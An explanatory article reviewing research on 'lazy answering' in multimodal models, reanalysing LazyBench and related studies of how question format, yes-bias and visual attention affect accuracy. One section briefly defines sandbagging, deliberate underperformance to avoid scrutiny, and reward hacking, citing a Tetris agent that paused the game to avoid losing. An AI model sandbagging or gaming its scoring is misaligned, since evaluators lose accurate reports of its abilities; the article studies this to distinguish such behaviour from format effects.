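# Lazy answering in large AI models: how the form of a question changes what a model shows it knows

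## What is a lazy answer?

An AI model's answer is lazy if it is worse than the one the same model gives when the form of the request makes it do more work. An answer is also lazy if it is right only because a cue in the question gave it away. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*. They showed GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes both images and text, a picture of a man in a cap and asked whether the cap was beige. The model wrongly answered yes. When they asked it to describe the cap, it got the colour right.

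"Lazy" describes the behaviour and implies no motive. The cap could come from low effort, a habit of answering "yes", or luck in one of the two answers.

### Models and tests

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to do tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model reads a request and produces its reply one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. Answering "Yes" usually takes a single token, while a paragraph may take a hundred.

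Many current models are multimodal, meaning they process other kinds of data as well as text. In a common design, an image encoder turns a picture into a series of numerical vectors, and the language model processes these together with the tokens of the question. The encoder can lose detail. If it turns two visibly different pictures into nearly the same vectors, the language model has little information to distinguish them.

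Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. For images, the classic task is visual question answering, in which the model receives a picture and an ordinary-language question about it, and has to answer.

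Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set out that task in its general form and built a dataset of about 760,000 questions on 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes. They told the people writing the questions to stump an imaginary smart robot, and to ask only questions that nobody could answer without the picture. Ten other people then answered each question. The test had two versions from the start. In the open-ended version, a model's answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten people had given exactly the same one. In the multiple-choice version, the model picked from 18 candidates, some of them supplied by people who had answered without seeing the picture. In both versions, 89% of the answers were a single word, so a model could do well without ever producing a sentence about the image.

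### One sleeveless suit, four formats

Most later tests use one of four formats: yes/no, multiple choice, short answer or description. Zhao and colleagues compare all four in LazyBench, a small benchmark of 101 images with four requests about a single detail in each image. One image shows a motorcycle racer in a sleeveless racing suit.

| Format | What the tester asks | Right answer | Odds of a lucky guess |
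|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is the racer's suit long-sleeved? | No | 50% |
| Multiple choice | Is he wearing a sleeveless suit, a long-sleeved suit or nothing on his upper body? | A sleeveless suit | 33% |
| Short answer | What is he wearing on his upper body? | A sleeveless racing suit | Low |
| Description | Describe the outfit on his upper body | Any account that makes the missing sleeves clear | Near zero |

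Yes/no and multiple-choice questions are closed because the answer comes from a short fixed set. Short-answer questions are open because the model has to find its own words. Description tasks are also open, but the model must also choose which details to mention. For the racer item, the description request doesn't mention sleeves. One correct response called the garment a sleeveless protective vest and also described the padding, the yellow accents and the number 61.

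Descriptions are harder to mark than answers to closed questions because they take judgement. Zhao and colleagues wrote a short true statement for each image and counted a description as right if it matched the statement, meant the same thing or contained it. For a picture of a runner seen from behind, they accepted a description that placed the camera low, behind the runner and slightly to the left. A description that put the camera at the runner's side was wrong, and so was a refusal or an answer about something else.

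They call description the harder task in the narrow sense that a model that has not made out the suit has almost no chance of describing it correctly by accident. Both tasks concern the same garment, and description requires no more reasoning than the yes/no question. But the yes/no question also falsely suggests that the suit has long sleeves, which the description task does not. A model that tends to go along with whatever a question suggests would therefore get the yes/no question wrong and still describe the suit correctly, however carefully it had processed the picture.

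### Four possible outcomes

When a tester checks the same fact with a closed and an open question, there are four ways it can go.

| | Open question right | Open question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed question right** | The model probably has the fact | A lucky guess or a shortcut; the closed score is too high |
| **Closed question wrong** | The model can produce the fact but did not use it; the closed score is too low | The model probably lacks the fact |

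People have used "lazy" for both of the mixed outcomes, but the two are different problems. If a model wrongly calls the racer's suit long-sleeved and then describes a sleeveless vest, it has an ability that its answer to the closed question didn't show. *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. When asked to compare the colours of a frisbee and a dress, seven out of eight models answered wrongly, although all eight called the frisbee white and the dress red when they took one object at a time. Zhao and colleagues measure how often this happens with the "lazy rate", the share of a model's wrongly answered closed questions for which it described the detail correctly. For yes/no questions, the rate was above half for all eleven models in their main comparison.

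Suppose the model correctly says that the suit is not long-sleeved, but describes a leather jacket when it has to use its own words. Its answer to the closed question then suggests an ability it may not have. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary history students. Alice has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob memorised the book the night before. The exam has multiple-choice questions, such as whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants. Bob gets the better grade, though an essay question would probably have exposed his lack of understanding.

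The remedies also differ. Rewording the request may be enough if the model has the ability but the closed question fails to bring it out. Rewording will not supply a missing ability, so the test or the model's training needs fixing instead.

Average scores can hide both problems at once. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 facts right only in the open format and another 20 right only in the closed format. Its accuracy is the same in both formats, so the format gap (the difference in accuracy on the same content asked in two formats) is zero, even though its answers contradict each other on 40 facts. Only an item-by-item comparison would reveal this.

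### Allowing for luck

A model can answer closed questions correctly by guessing, so raw scores from different question formats are hard to compare. The chance level of a test is the accuracy that random guessing would reach, which is 50% for yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer and 1/k for questions with k options.

A model that knows 40% of the facts on a test and guesses at random on the rest would score 70% on yes/no questions, which is the 40% it knows plus half of the remaining 60%. With three options it would score 60%, because it would guess a third of the remaining 60% correctly. On open questions, where guessing hardly helps, it would score about 40%. Guessing can therefore produce what looks like a wide format gap even though the model knows the same facts in every format.

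The standard correction works backwards from the score. If a is the accuracy and k the number of options, the corrected score is

(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This gives (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4 for the yes/no test and (0.6 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.4 for the three-option test. Both scores now match the open-format score. A perfect score stays at 1, and pure guessing scores 0 on average.

The idea comes from educational testing, and recent AI benchmarks have adopted it. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026), a study of how models read charts, adapts a correction of this kind from that literature. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, applies the formula above to each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options. A right answer scores 1, and the penalty for a wrong one is larger when there are fewer options (−1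 on a yes/no question, −0.5 with three options). The correction can change how impressive a result looks. In *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on data from industrial robots, none of six leading models scored above 50% on the structured questions after an adjustment for chance.

The formula assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options, but some models don't. Zhao and colleagues found that one small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered "yes" to every yes/no question. It scored 0% on a set where every right answer was "no" and 100% where every right answer was "yes". The correction turns those scores into −1 and 1, and neither number measures what the model recognized in the pictures. To account for a fixed preference like this, testers need to balance the number of questions whose right answer is "yes" or "no", or ask the same question in opposite ways.

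Luck also produces one of the two mixed outcomes more often than the other. A model that cannot describe a detail and guesses at random on the yes/no question will be right half the time. Some cases of "closed right, open wrong" will therefore turn up in any test, and they are evidence of a shortcut only when there are more than guessing would produce. A correct description after a wrong yes/no answer is much harder to attribute to luck, though a lenient marker could still produce a few.

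### Failures that look similar

The simplest alternative to laziness is inability. If the image encoder has lost the detail that the racer's arms are bare, the model will get the suit wrong in every question format. Its answer isn't lazy, because it couldn't have given a better one.

Bengio and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. A tester can identify a hallucination by checking a single answer against the facts, but needs two answers from the same model to show that one of them was lazy. An answer can be both. A confident "yes" to the long-sleeve question is a hallucination by this definition, and it is also a lazy answer if the model goes on to describe the suit correctly.

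Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is the hardest to tell apart from laziness by results alone, because in both cases the model scores below what it can do. Sandbagging involves a reason to score badly, such as avoiding further scrutiny or restrictions. To show sandbagging, a tester would need evidence that the model's performance depends on the consequences of a good score, and a gap between two question formats doesn't show that.

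Tampering with a grader means interfering with the marking, for instance by rewriting the program that checks the answers. Lazy answering involves no such interference. Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in the scoring rule, lies between the two. For example, Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

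### Where the word came from

The idea of a lazy answer is older than the term. Geirhos and colleagues grouped a range of known failures under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One image classifier recognised cows well on grass but not in other settings. Another system detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying which hospital a scan came from, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals. Animals also use shortcuts. In one experiment, rats seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart, but the researchers found that they were smelling the paint.

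To explain why networks learn such rules, the paper borrows the "principle of least effort" from linguistics, where it refers to speakers' tendency to shorten and simplify what they say. For a neural network, "effort" means how easily it learns a given rule during training, before anyone asks it a question. That depends on the network's design, its training data, the measure of error it learns from and the method that adjusts the network.

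In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from training to prompting, where a language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples without further training. They gave models examples of reviews labelled positive or negative, and planted a trigger, such as an ordinary word or a neutral sentence, in the examples with one of the labels. Then they put the same trigger into test reviews that deserved the other label. On one set of film reviews, a trigger word cut the accuracy of the larger of two GPT-2 models from 63% to 22%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model was evidently following the trigger. When the trigger was in the examples but not in the test reviews, accuracy changed by only a few points.

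Larger models generally lost more, which the researchers call surprising. But on product reviews with a trigger sentence, the largest model they tested lost less than its smaller versions. All six models were small by present standards.

In that work, a lazy model was one that took a shortcut. A year later, Zhao and colleagues used "laziness" for nearly the reverse, where a model fails the easy question but answers the harder one correctly. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) uses the word in a third sense, familiar from users' complaints about GPT-4, for models that cut a response short or carry out only some parts of a request. A model can under-deliver in this way even when everything it writes is correct.

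## How often do models get a yes/no question wrong about something they can describe?

The main evidence comes from LazyBench. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, described the relevant detail correctly for 85 of the 101 images but got the yes/no question wrong for 30 of those 85 (35%). That is a high error rate for questions that guessing should get right half the time. The rate on ordinary questions is probably much lower, because the researchers picked questions that a similar model had failed, and the right answer to every yes/no question was "no".

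### Building LazyBench

Zhao and colleagues wanted questions that are easy for people and hard for models. They started with CLIP, a program trained to match pictures with captions, whose image encoder is used in many multimodal models. The encoder turns each picture into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how closely their directions match, with a maximum of 1. They searched two image collections for pairs with a similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, and kept those that looked clearly different to a person. In such a pair, CLIP has probably failed to encode something in at least one picture, or encoded it wrongly.

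Next they wrote yes/no questions about the differences, tried them on the web version of GPT-4V and kept the ones it got wrong. They then wrote the requests in the other three formats, for a total of 404 questions. They shuffled the multiple-choice options, but "no" was the right answer to every yes/no question.

They tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba and from the open LLaVA family. The numbers in the LLaVA names are model sizes, so 13B means 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These are the scores of seven of the eleven, in per cent.

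| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Short answer | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 78.2 | 69.4 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 50.5 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4V | 28.7 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 69.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 47.5 | 64.4 | 60.4 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-34B | 56.4 | 66.3 | 55.4 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7 | 54.5 | 48.5 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.7 | 52.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 |

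Nine of the eleven models did best when asked for a description, and ten did worst on yes/no questions. Six models got fewer than 36% of the yes/no questions right. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Either these models tended to answer "yes", or the pictures misled them.

### What goes into the lazy rate

GPT-4o's lazy rate on the yes/no questions was 75%. It got 61 of the 101 questions right and 40 wrong, and it correctly described 75% of the 40 details it got wrong, which is 30. Its description accuracy of 84.2% means 85 correct descriptions in total, and the other counts in the table follow by subtraction.

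| GPT-4o | Description right | Description wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes/no right** | 55 | 6 | 61 |
| **Yes/no wrong** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Total** | 85 | 16 | 101 |

GPT-4o described 84% of all the details correctly. It described 90% (55 of 61) correctly when it had got the yes/no question about the detail right, but only 75% when it had got the question wrong. So a wrong yes/no answer was a mild sign that the model had trouble making out the picture.

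If the two answers were independent, the lazy rate would equal the description accuracy. Suppose coin flips decided the yes/no answers and GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. About 50 of the yes/no answers would be wrong, and GPT-4o would correctly describe about 84% of the details they concerned, so the lazy rate would be about 84%. We should therefore expect a high lazy rate from any model that describes well and makes some yes/no errors, whatever causes the errors.

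The same reconstruction works for seven of the other models, allowing for a few apparent misprints. It fails for GPT-4V, Claude 3 and LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose published rates are inconsistent with each other. The lazy rates for multiple choice have a different problem, which the yes/no rates don't share. GPT-4o failed 22 multiple-choice questions, so its published lazy rate of 37.5% would mean 8.25 lazy answers. All eleven multiple-choice rates give whole numbers of answers when treated as percentages of the failed yes/no questions instead, which suggests that the researchers divided by the wrong total.

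### Are stronger models lazier?

The strongest models had some of the highest lazy rates, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that laziness persists or even grows as models improve. But a model that gives more accurate descriptions will have a higher lazy rate for that reason alone. Across the eleven models they tested, the correlation between lazy rate and description accuracy is about 0.83.

A more direct measure is how often a model failed the yes/no question about details it described correctly. The table gives both measures for the eight models with consistent counts.

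| Model | Details described correctly | Lazy answers | Lazy rate (share of failed yes/no questions) | Share of correctly described details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 30 | 75% | 35% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 77 | 35 | 70% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 71 | 48 | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 70 | 31 | 58% | 44% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 68 | 43 | 66% | 63% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 67 | 30 | 59% | 45% |
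| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-34B | 66 | 26 | 59% | 39% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 56 | 38 | 56% | 68% |

GPT-4o has the highest lazy rate of the eight models, but it failed the yes/no question on the smallest share of the details it could describe (last column). LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B has almost the same lazy rate but failed on 68% of the details it could describe, about twice GPT-4o's share. Judged by this share, the stronger models look less lazy, if anything.

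The samples are small. GPT-4o's lazy rate is based on 40 wrong answers, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 86%, which includes Claude 3's rate of 62%.

### Do the models just tend to say "yes"?

Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with whatever a question suggests, which is called acquiescence bias. The equivalent in a model is yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows. Since every right answer in LazyBench was "no", this bias alone could account for many of the failures.

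Zhao and colleagues saw the problem and ran three checks. In one, they had GPT-4-turbo write a question about something unrelated to each image, so the correct answer was again "no". GPT-4o got 96% of these right and Claude 3 got 88%, so neither says "yes" to everything. LLaVA-1.5-13B wrongly answered "yes" to about a third of them.

This rules out only an extreme bias. A mild bias towards "yes" has little effect on questions unrelated to the picture, because their answers are obvious. It could still affect the original questions, where the model may be unsure because the researchers chose pictures that an encoder confuses.

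The reversed questions are a better check because averaging results from the original and reversed versions largely cancels out a fixed bias towards one answer. GPT-4-turbo rewrote each question so that the right answer became "yes". The motorcycle racer question, for example, would ask whether the suit is sleeveless. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60.4% on the original questions to 81.2% on the reversed ones.

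| Model | Original ("no" is right) | Reversed ("yes" is right) | Average | Description | Gap on original questions | Gap on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 81.2 | 70.8 | 84.2 | 24 | 13 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 50.5 | 64.4 | 57.4 | 76.2 | 26 | 19 |
| GPT-4V | 28.7 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 69.8 | 41 | 23 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 47.5 | 68.3 | 57.9 | 69.3 | 22 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-34B | 56.4 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.4 | 9 | 11 |
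| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7 | 57.4 | 46.0 | 59.3 | 25 | 13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.7 | 80.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 14 | −9 |

GPT-4o's gap between description and yes/no accuracy shrinks from about 24 points to 13. The gaps for GPT-4V, Claude 3 and Qwen-VL-Max also shrink by nearly half, and the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B reverses. A good part of the original result therefore came from asking only questions whose answer was "no".

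But Claude 3 said "yes" to 65% of the original questions and to 57% of the reversed ones, so its answers barely depended on which was true. A moderate lean towards "yes" would not produce such similar rates in a model that could otherwise tell the two cases apart. Yet Claude 3's descriptions of the same details were right 59% of the time. The averages also include lucky guesses. The standard correction for guessing between two options lowers GPT-4o's 70.8% to 42%, about half its description accuracy.

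The third check was the reverse rate, which is the share of wrongly described details for which the model got the yes/no question right. It was lower than the lazy rate for every model (37.5% against 75% for GPT-4o), and Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that laziness is real. The comparison adds less than it seems to. Let L be the number of details that a model got right only in the description, R the number it got right only in the yes/no question, and N the number it got wrong in both. Then

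lazy rate = L / (L + N)

reverse rate = R / (R + N)

Because N is the same in both, the lazy rate is higher exactly when L is larger than R, which happens exactly when the model gets more descriptions right than yes/no questions. So the comparison shows only that description accuracy was higher, which yes-bias could also explain.

The reverse rate is lower than guessing should give. The eight models with consistent counts described 248 details wrongly and got the yes/no question right for 93 of them, or 37.5%. The models may have leaned towards "yes" when unsure. They may also have misread the picture as its near-twin, for which "yes" would often have been the right answer.

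### The effect of filtering on failures

Selecting yes/no questions that a model has failed can make it look worse at yes/no questions than at descriptions, even if it is equally good at both. For example, a model might get 80% of questions right in every format, with its mistakes falling at random. If a tester keeps only the yes/no questions it failed and then asks for descriptions of the same details, the model will score 80% on the descriptions and zero on the yes/no questions. If the tester asked the yes/no questions again, that score would return to 80%.

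GPT-4V's score did not recover nearly as much. The web version had failed these questions, and GPT-4-Vision-preview, the version in the main test, got 29% of them right. Most of the failures evidently recurred, although a consistent bias toward answering "yes" would also produce that pattern.

The filter matters less for the other ten models because the researchers didn't select questions based on those models' mistakes. It may still have lowered their yes/no scores, since models with similar encoders or training data could get the same questions wrong. The researchers didn't filter the description requests or the reversed questions this way, so GPT-4o's 13-point gap still mixes unfiltered yes/no questions with ones chosen for their difficulty.

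### Ordinary questions

To see whether the problem also affects established benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on 1,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2, a later version of the VQA dataset. They did not select the questions by whether a model had failed them, and the right answers included both "yes" and "no". LLaVA got 192 wrong.

A program called Doby (from "Don't be lazy") then used GPT-4 models to turn each failed question and its right answer into a short statement, write a matching description request, and compare LLaVA's description with the statement. It classed 79 of the 192 failures (41%) as lazy, although the paper's abstract gives this share as "about half". Those 79 failures are 8% of all the questions, a far lower share than on LazyBench, where the same model gave lazy answers to 35 of 101 questions.

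Some of the 79 cases are clear. LLaVA answered that a woman's bed was not made, then described it as neatly made with a white bedspread. Others are doubtful. One question was whether an open-top bus is a good idea for a rainy day, which calls for judgement more than sight. For a picture of a cat with a digitally added tie, Doby asked the model to describe "if the cat is really wearing a necktie". That is still a yes/no question, and the word "really" hints at the answer. The researchers also give no count of wrong descriptions among the 808 questions that LLaVA got right, so the 79 cases can't be compared with the opposite kind of error.

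On other unfiltered sets, models usually score higher on closed questions. In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 images from existing benchmarks and asked about the same fact in several formats. "True" and "false" were correct equally often. On basic perception, GPT-4o scored 89% on true/false questions, 79% on multiple choice and 62% on short answers. Correcting for guessing lowers the first two scores to about 78% and 73%, but the order stays the same. The short-answer score may be lower partly because answers had to match the expected wording closely.

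The models in that study still contradicted themselves. A LLaVA model described a man wearing a dinosaur costume, then answered "no" when asked whether a human was playing the dinosaur. For most models, the true/false answers also agreed with the model's own captions less often than the short answers did, so a format can produce both the highest accuracy and the most contradictions.

More recent models also do better on closed questions. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points when researchers asked about the same images without giving answer options. Some of the open answers may have described a plant's condition correctly without using the dataset's name for it.

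*V-FAT* (2026), a benchmark for cases where text biases conflict with what an image shows, has more mixed results. Models gave the answer that fitted the image on 59% of multiple-choice questions and 50% of open ones. But they also gave the biased answer more often on multiple-choice questions (32%) than on open ones (17%). Open questions led to more errors of other kinds, such as off-topic answers.

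### Failing a closed question after getting the open one right

In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had already answered correctly in its own words and measured how often it then failed a closed version. They call such failures cross-framing inconsistency.

The researchers used GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs, and SeedBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many visual tasks. They removed the existing yes/no questions from GQA and hid SeedBench's answer options. Each model answered the resulting open questions, and the researchers kept only the ones it got right. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then rewrote these as yes/no questions. It also wrote multiple-choice options for the GQA questions, while the researchers restored SeedBench's original options. If a model got either the yes/no or the multiple-choice version wrong,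 the item counted as inconsistent.

On GQA, the rate was above 15% for all three model families tested (Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V). On SeedBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 38% on its worst task. Questions about counting and about the positions of several objects were among the most affected. Fan and colleagues attribute many of these errors to changes in how the model attends to the image.

The closed questions should have been easy, because GPT-5.1 was told to write wrong options that a model could readily dismiss. For yes/no questions whose right answer was to be "no", it was told to use a clearly false alternative. The selection starts from successes on the open question, whereas LazyBench starts from failures on the closed one.

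Even so, 15% is probably too high an estimate of how often a model fails a yes/no question about something it has seen correctly, because it includes failures on either the yes/no or the multiple-choice question. If a model got 8% of each type wrong and the errors were independent, the combined rate would be 15%.

Faulty rewriting could inflate this figure. Human reviewers judged that 96.5% of the rewritten yes/no questions and 94.8% of the multiple-choice ones had the right answer attached. If every faulty question made the model lose a mark and no item had two faults, bad rewrites would account for nearly nine percentage points. Many would presumably do no harm, so their actual contribution should be smaller. Some of the original open answers may also have been correct by luck. A model would get a few of those wrong under any rewording, including a second open question, but the measure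 doesn't include one for comparison.

The researchers dropped every question that a model got wrong in the open format, so the test can't show how many of those the model would have got right by answering "yes" or choosing a letter. The inconsistency rate is evidence that models can get closed questions wrong even when they can produce the relevant facts, but it doesn't show that they do worse on closed questions overall.

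### Counting the errors in both directions

Wu and Latecki counted both kinds of disagreement. They asked eight open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 670 yes/no questions from GQA about whether two things in a picture had the same colour or material. They also asked the models for the colour or material of each thing separately, and used those two descriptions to work out what the yes/no answer should have been.

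The models gave 5,360 yes/no answers and got 1,679 wrong. For 1,113 of the wrong answers (66%), the model's own descriptions led to the right one. The reverse, a correct yes/no answer with descriptions that led to the wrong one, happened 283 times, so the first kind of mismatch was about four times as common. The models got the yes/no question wrong in roughly a quarter of the cases where their descriptions led to the right answer, and possibly slightly more, because some descriptions were missing.

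The 66% includes cases where wrong descriptions happened to lead to the right answer. For example, a model that calls a red dress orange and a white frisbee grey will still correctly conclude that their colours differ. Wu and Latecki checked the descriptions against GQA's annotations and found that both were right in 72% of the cases where descriptions corrected a wrong answer. The figure rises to 78% if words used by at least six of the eight models also count as right. So for about half of all wrong yes/no answers, the model described both things correctly.

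Five of the eight models favoured "different" and three favoured "same". Qwen3.5-9B was right on 97% of the pairs that differed and only 26% of those that matched, so it mostly answered "different". InternVL3.5-8B favoured "same", and was right on 52% of the pairs that differed and 76% of those that matched.

Rewording the question distinguishes a bias toward one word from a bias toward one verdict. When the researchers asked about the same pair once as "same?" and once as "different?", LLaVA-1.5-7B contradicted itself on 92% of the questions, which means it nearly always gave the same word both times. Qwen3.5-9B contradicted itself on only 6%. It switched between "yes" and "no" as the wording required and kept judging that the two things differed, so a test for yes-bias would detect LLaVA's bias but miss Qwen's.

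Work on text questions also shows that models don't all lean towards "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a lean towards "no" in English, whereas people usually lean towards "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leans in both directions, depending on the model.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains why a single yes/no question can't identify the cause. The answer combines a verdict, a word and an option's position in the list, and a model may favor a particular verdict, word or position. The study varied these separately for ten leading models on moral dilemmas and found that the form of the bias differed between models. A set of LazyBench questions whose answer is always "no" will therefore make some models look lazier than they are and others less lazy. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-34B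 may be one that looks less lazy than it is, since it scored slightly better on the original questions than on the reversed ones.

No one seems to have published a rerun of LazyBench itself on models from 2025 or 2026. The studies by Fan and colleagues and by Wu and Latecki tested open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Neither study covers the largest commercial models, so the rate for those could be quite different.

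## Why might a closed question make a model look less closely?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a yes/no question gives a model only a "quick glance" at the image, because the model can consult the image each time it generates a token and a yes/no answer has fewer tokens than a description. They did not test this hypothesis, partly because they could not inspect the internals of the commercial models.

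Later work on open models supports part of the idea: the format of a question does change how much a model uses the relevant part of an image. But answer length is probably not the main reason, and correcting the difference recovers only a little accuracy.

### How image information reaches an answer

A language model represents each token as a vector and updates it in a series of layers. The vectors from the image encoder, called image tokens, usually come before the tokens of the question. In each layer, every token collects information from itself and the tokens before it, through a process called attention:

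1. The model computes a "query" vector for the token it is updating, and a "key" and a "value" vector for each token that this one can draw on.
2. It compares the query with each key. A closer match gets a higher score.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It mixes the value vectors in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the token's existing vector.

The model predicts the next token from the final token's vector after the last layer. Visual attention is the attention weight that goes to the image tokens. Because the weights add up to 1, more weight on the text means less on the image.

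Even for a one-word answer such as "Yes", a model with 30 layers can draw on the image 30 times before it produces the word, and the tokens of the question draw on the image too. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that models store information about the whole image in the tokens of the request. The model can use that information when it answers, without attending to the image tokens directly.

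A longer answer does not guarantee that a model looks more closely, either. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models relied less on the image and more on language priors (what a model expects from the words alone) as their responses went on. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026), a study of how models use visual symbols, cites work in which models wrote that they were re-examining an image without doing so. A description can still help in another way, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore build on details it has already written down, even if it never returns to the picture.

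### Measuring attention in three formats

Fan and colleagues tested whether the format of a question affects visual attention. They wrote each question in open, yes/no and multiple-choice forms. For a picture of a leather chair, they asked what the chair was made of, whether it was made of leather, and which of four materials it was made of (leather, fabric, wood or plastic).

They made 10,000 such sets from GQA and 300 from V\*, a benchmark of high-resolution images in which the relevant object is often small. Both datasets mark that object with a box. People checked a sample of the yes/no questions written from open ones and found that about 97% still concerned the same object, so the box usually still marked the right place to look.

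The main analysis used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a method called attention rollout, which estimates how much information reaches the answer from each input token, including by indirect routes. Let W be the matrix of attention weights in one layer, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. A token also keeps its old vector, so rollout treats each layer as half attention and half no change:

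A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Here I is the identity matrix, in which every token draws only on itself. The method then multiplies the layers together, starting from R(0) = I:

R(ℓ) = N(A(ℓ) · diag(S)) · R(ℓ − 1)

S corrects a bias caused by tokens drawing only on earlier ones, and N rescales each row to sum to 1. After the last layer, the rows for the answer give the estimated contribution of each input token. The sum of these contributions over all the image tokens is the total attention to the image, which the researchers call visual energy. The sum over the tokens inside the object's box is the box attention.

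For example, suppose a question token gives 40% of its attention to the image in one layer. In the next layer, the answer's token gives half of its attention to that question token and none to the image. If we count only direct attention, the image contributes nothing to the answer. Without the corrections, rollout estimates the image's contribution as (0.5 × 0.5) × (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05, or 5%.

On GQA, box attention was 19% for open questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and about 13% for multiple choice, a drop of roughly a third. On V\* it fell by about half. Total attention to the image also fell, and what remained was more spread out. More of it went to "sink" tokens, which attract a lot of attention although they have little to do with the question.

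The early layers behaved much the same in all three formats. Their behavior diverged in roughly layers 12 to 22, where earlier research had found that models combine visual and textual information, and the difference persisted in the later layers.

Four other models also gave the relevant object more attention when the question was open. But in one of them, Gemma 3, total attention to the image could be higher for yes/no questions than for open ones. Closed questions therefore reduce attention to the relevant object more consistently than they reduce attention to the image as a whole.

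These results count against the simplest version of the quick-glance hypothesis. The expected answers to the open questions were also short, such as "left", "leather" or "open". These take about as many tokens as "No", so answer length can hardly explain why the model attended more to the object.

The researchers also varied the question and the instruction (such as "Answer with Yes or No") separately. Changing the question altered the model's attention about three times as much as changing the instruction. One possible reason is that a closed question gives the model possible answers in the text, while an open question requires it to find an answer in the image.

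### Does the shift in attention cause the errors?

A model might pay less attention to the object in a closed question without losing accuracy, because checking whether a chair is leather may take less visual information than naming its material. Fan and colleagues tested this by steering, which means changing the model's attention weights while it processes a closed question.

They used two interventions. The first raised the weights on the entire image. If total attention to the image was 1.5 times as high for the open version of a question, they multiplied the weights on all image tokens by 1.5 and reduced the other weights to compensate. The second raised only the weights inside the object's box and kept total attention to the image constant. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

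| Dataset and format | More attention to the whole image | More attention to the relevant object |
|---|---|---|
| V\*, yes/no | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| V\*, multiple choice | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| GQA, yes/no | about +0.2 | about +1.3 |
| GQA, multiple choice | about +0.2 | about +1.3 |

On V\*, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers increased the multiplier. The image and the wording stayed the same, so this is better evidence that low attention causes wrong answers than a correlation between the two.

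But the gains are small. On V\*, they were a net five to nine questions out of 300. On GQA, the better intervention added 1.3 points, although models had failed a closed version of more than 15% of the questions they could answer in their own words. The two figures measure different things, but most of those failures probably remained after steering. Fan and colleagues call the misplaced attention the principal cause of the errors, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

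Steering may understate the effect because it corrects attention only roughly. The questions contain different tokens, so the researchers couldn't copy the full pattern of attention from one format to another. They could match only its overall strength or the share that fell on the object.

The second intervention may also overstate it. The boxes came from human annotations, so they in effect pointed the model to the right object. That could help with any difficult question, whatever caused the error. Applying the same boost to the open questions would show whether the closed ones benefit more.

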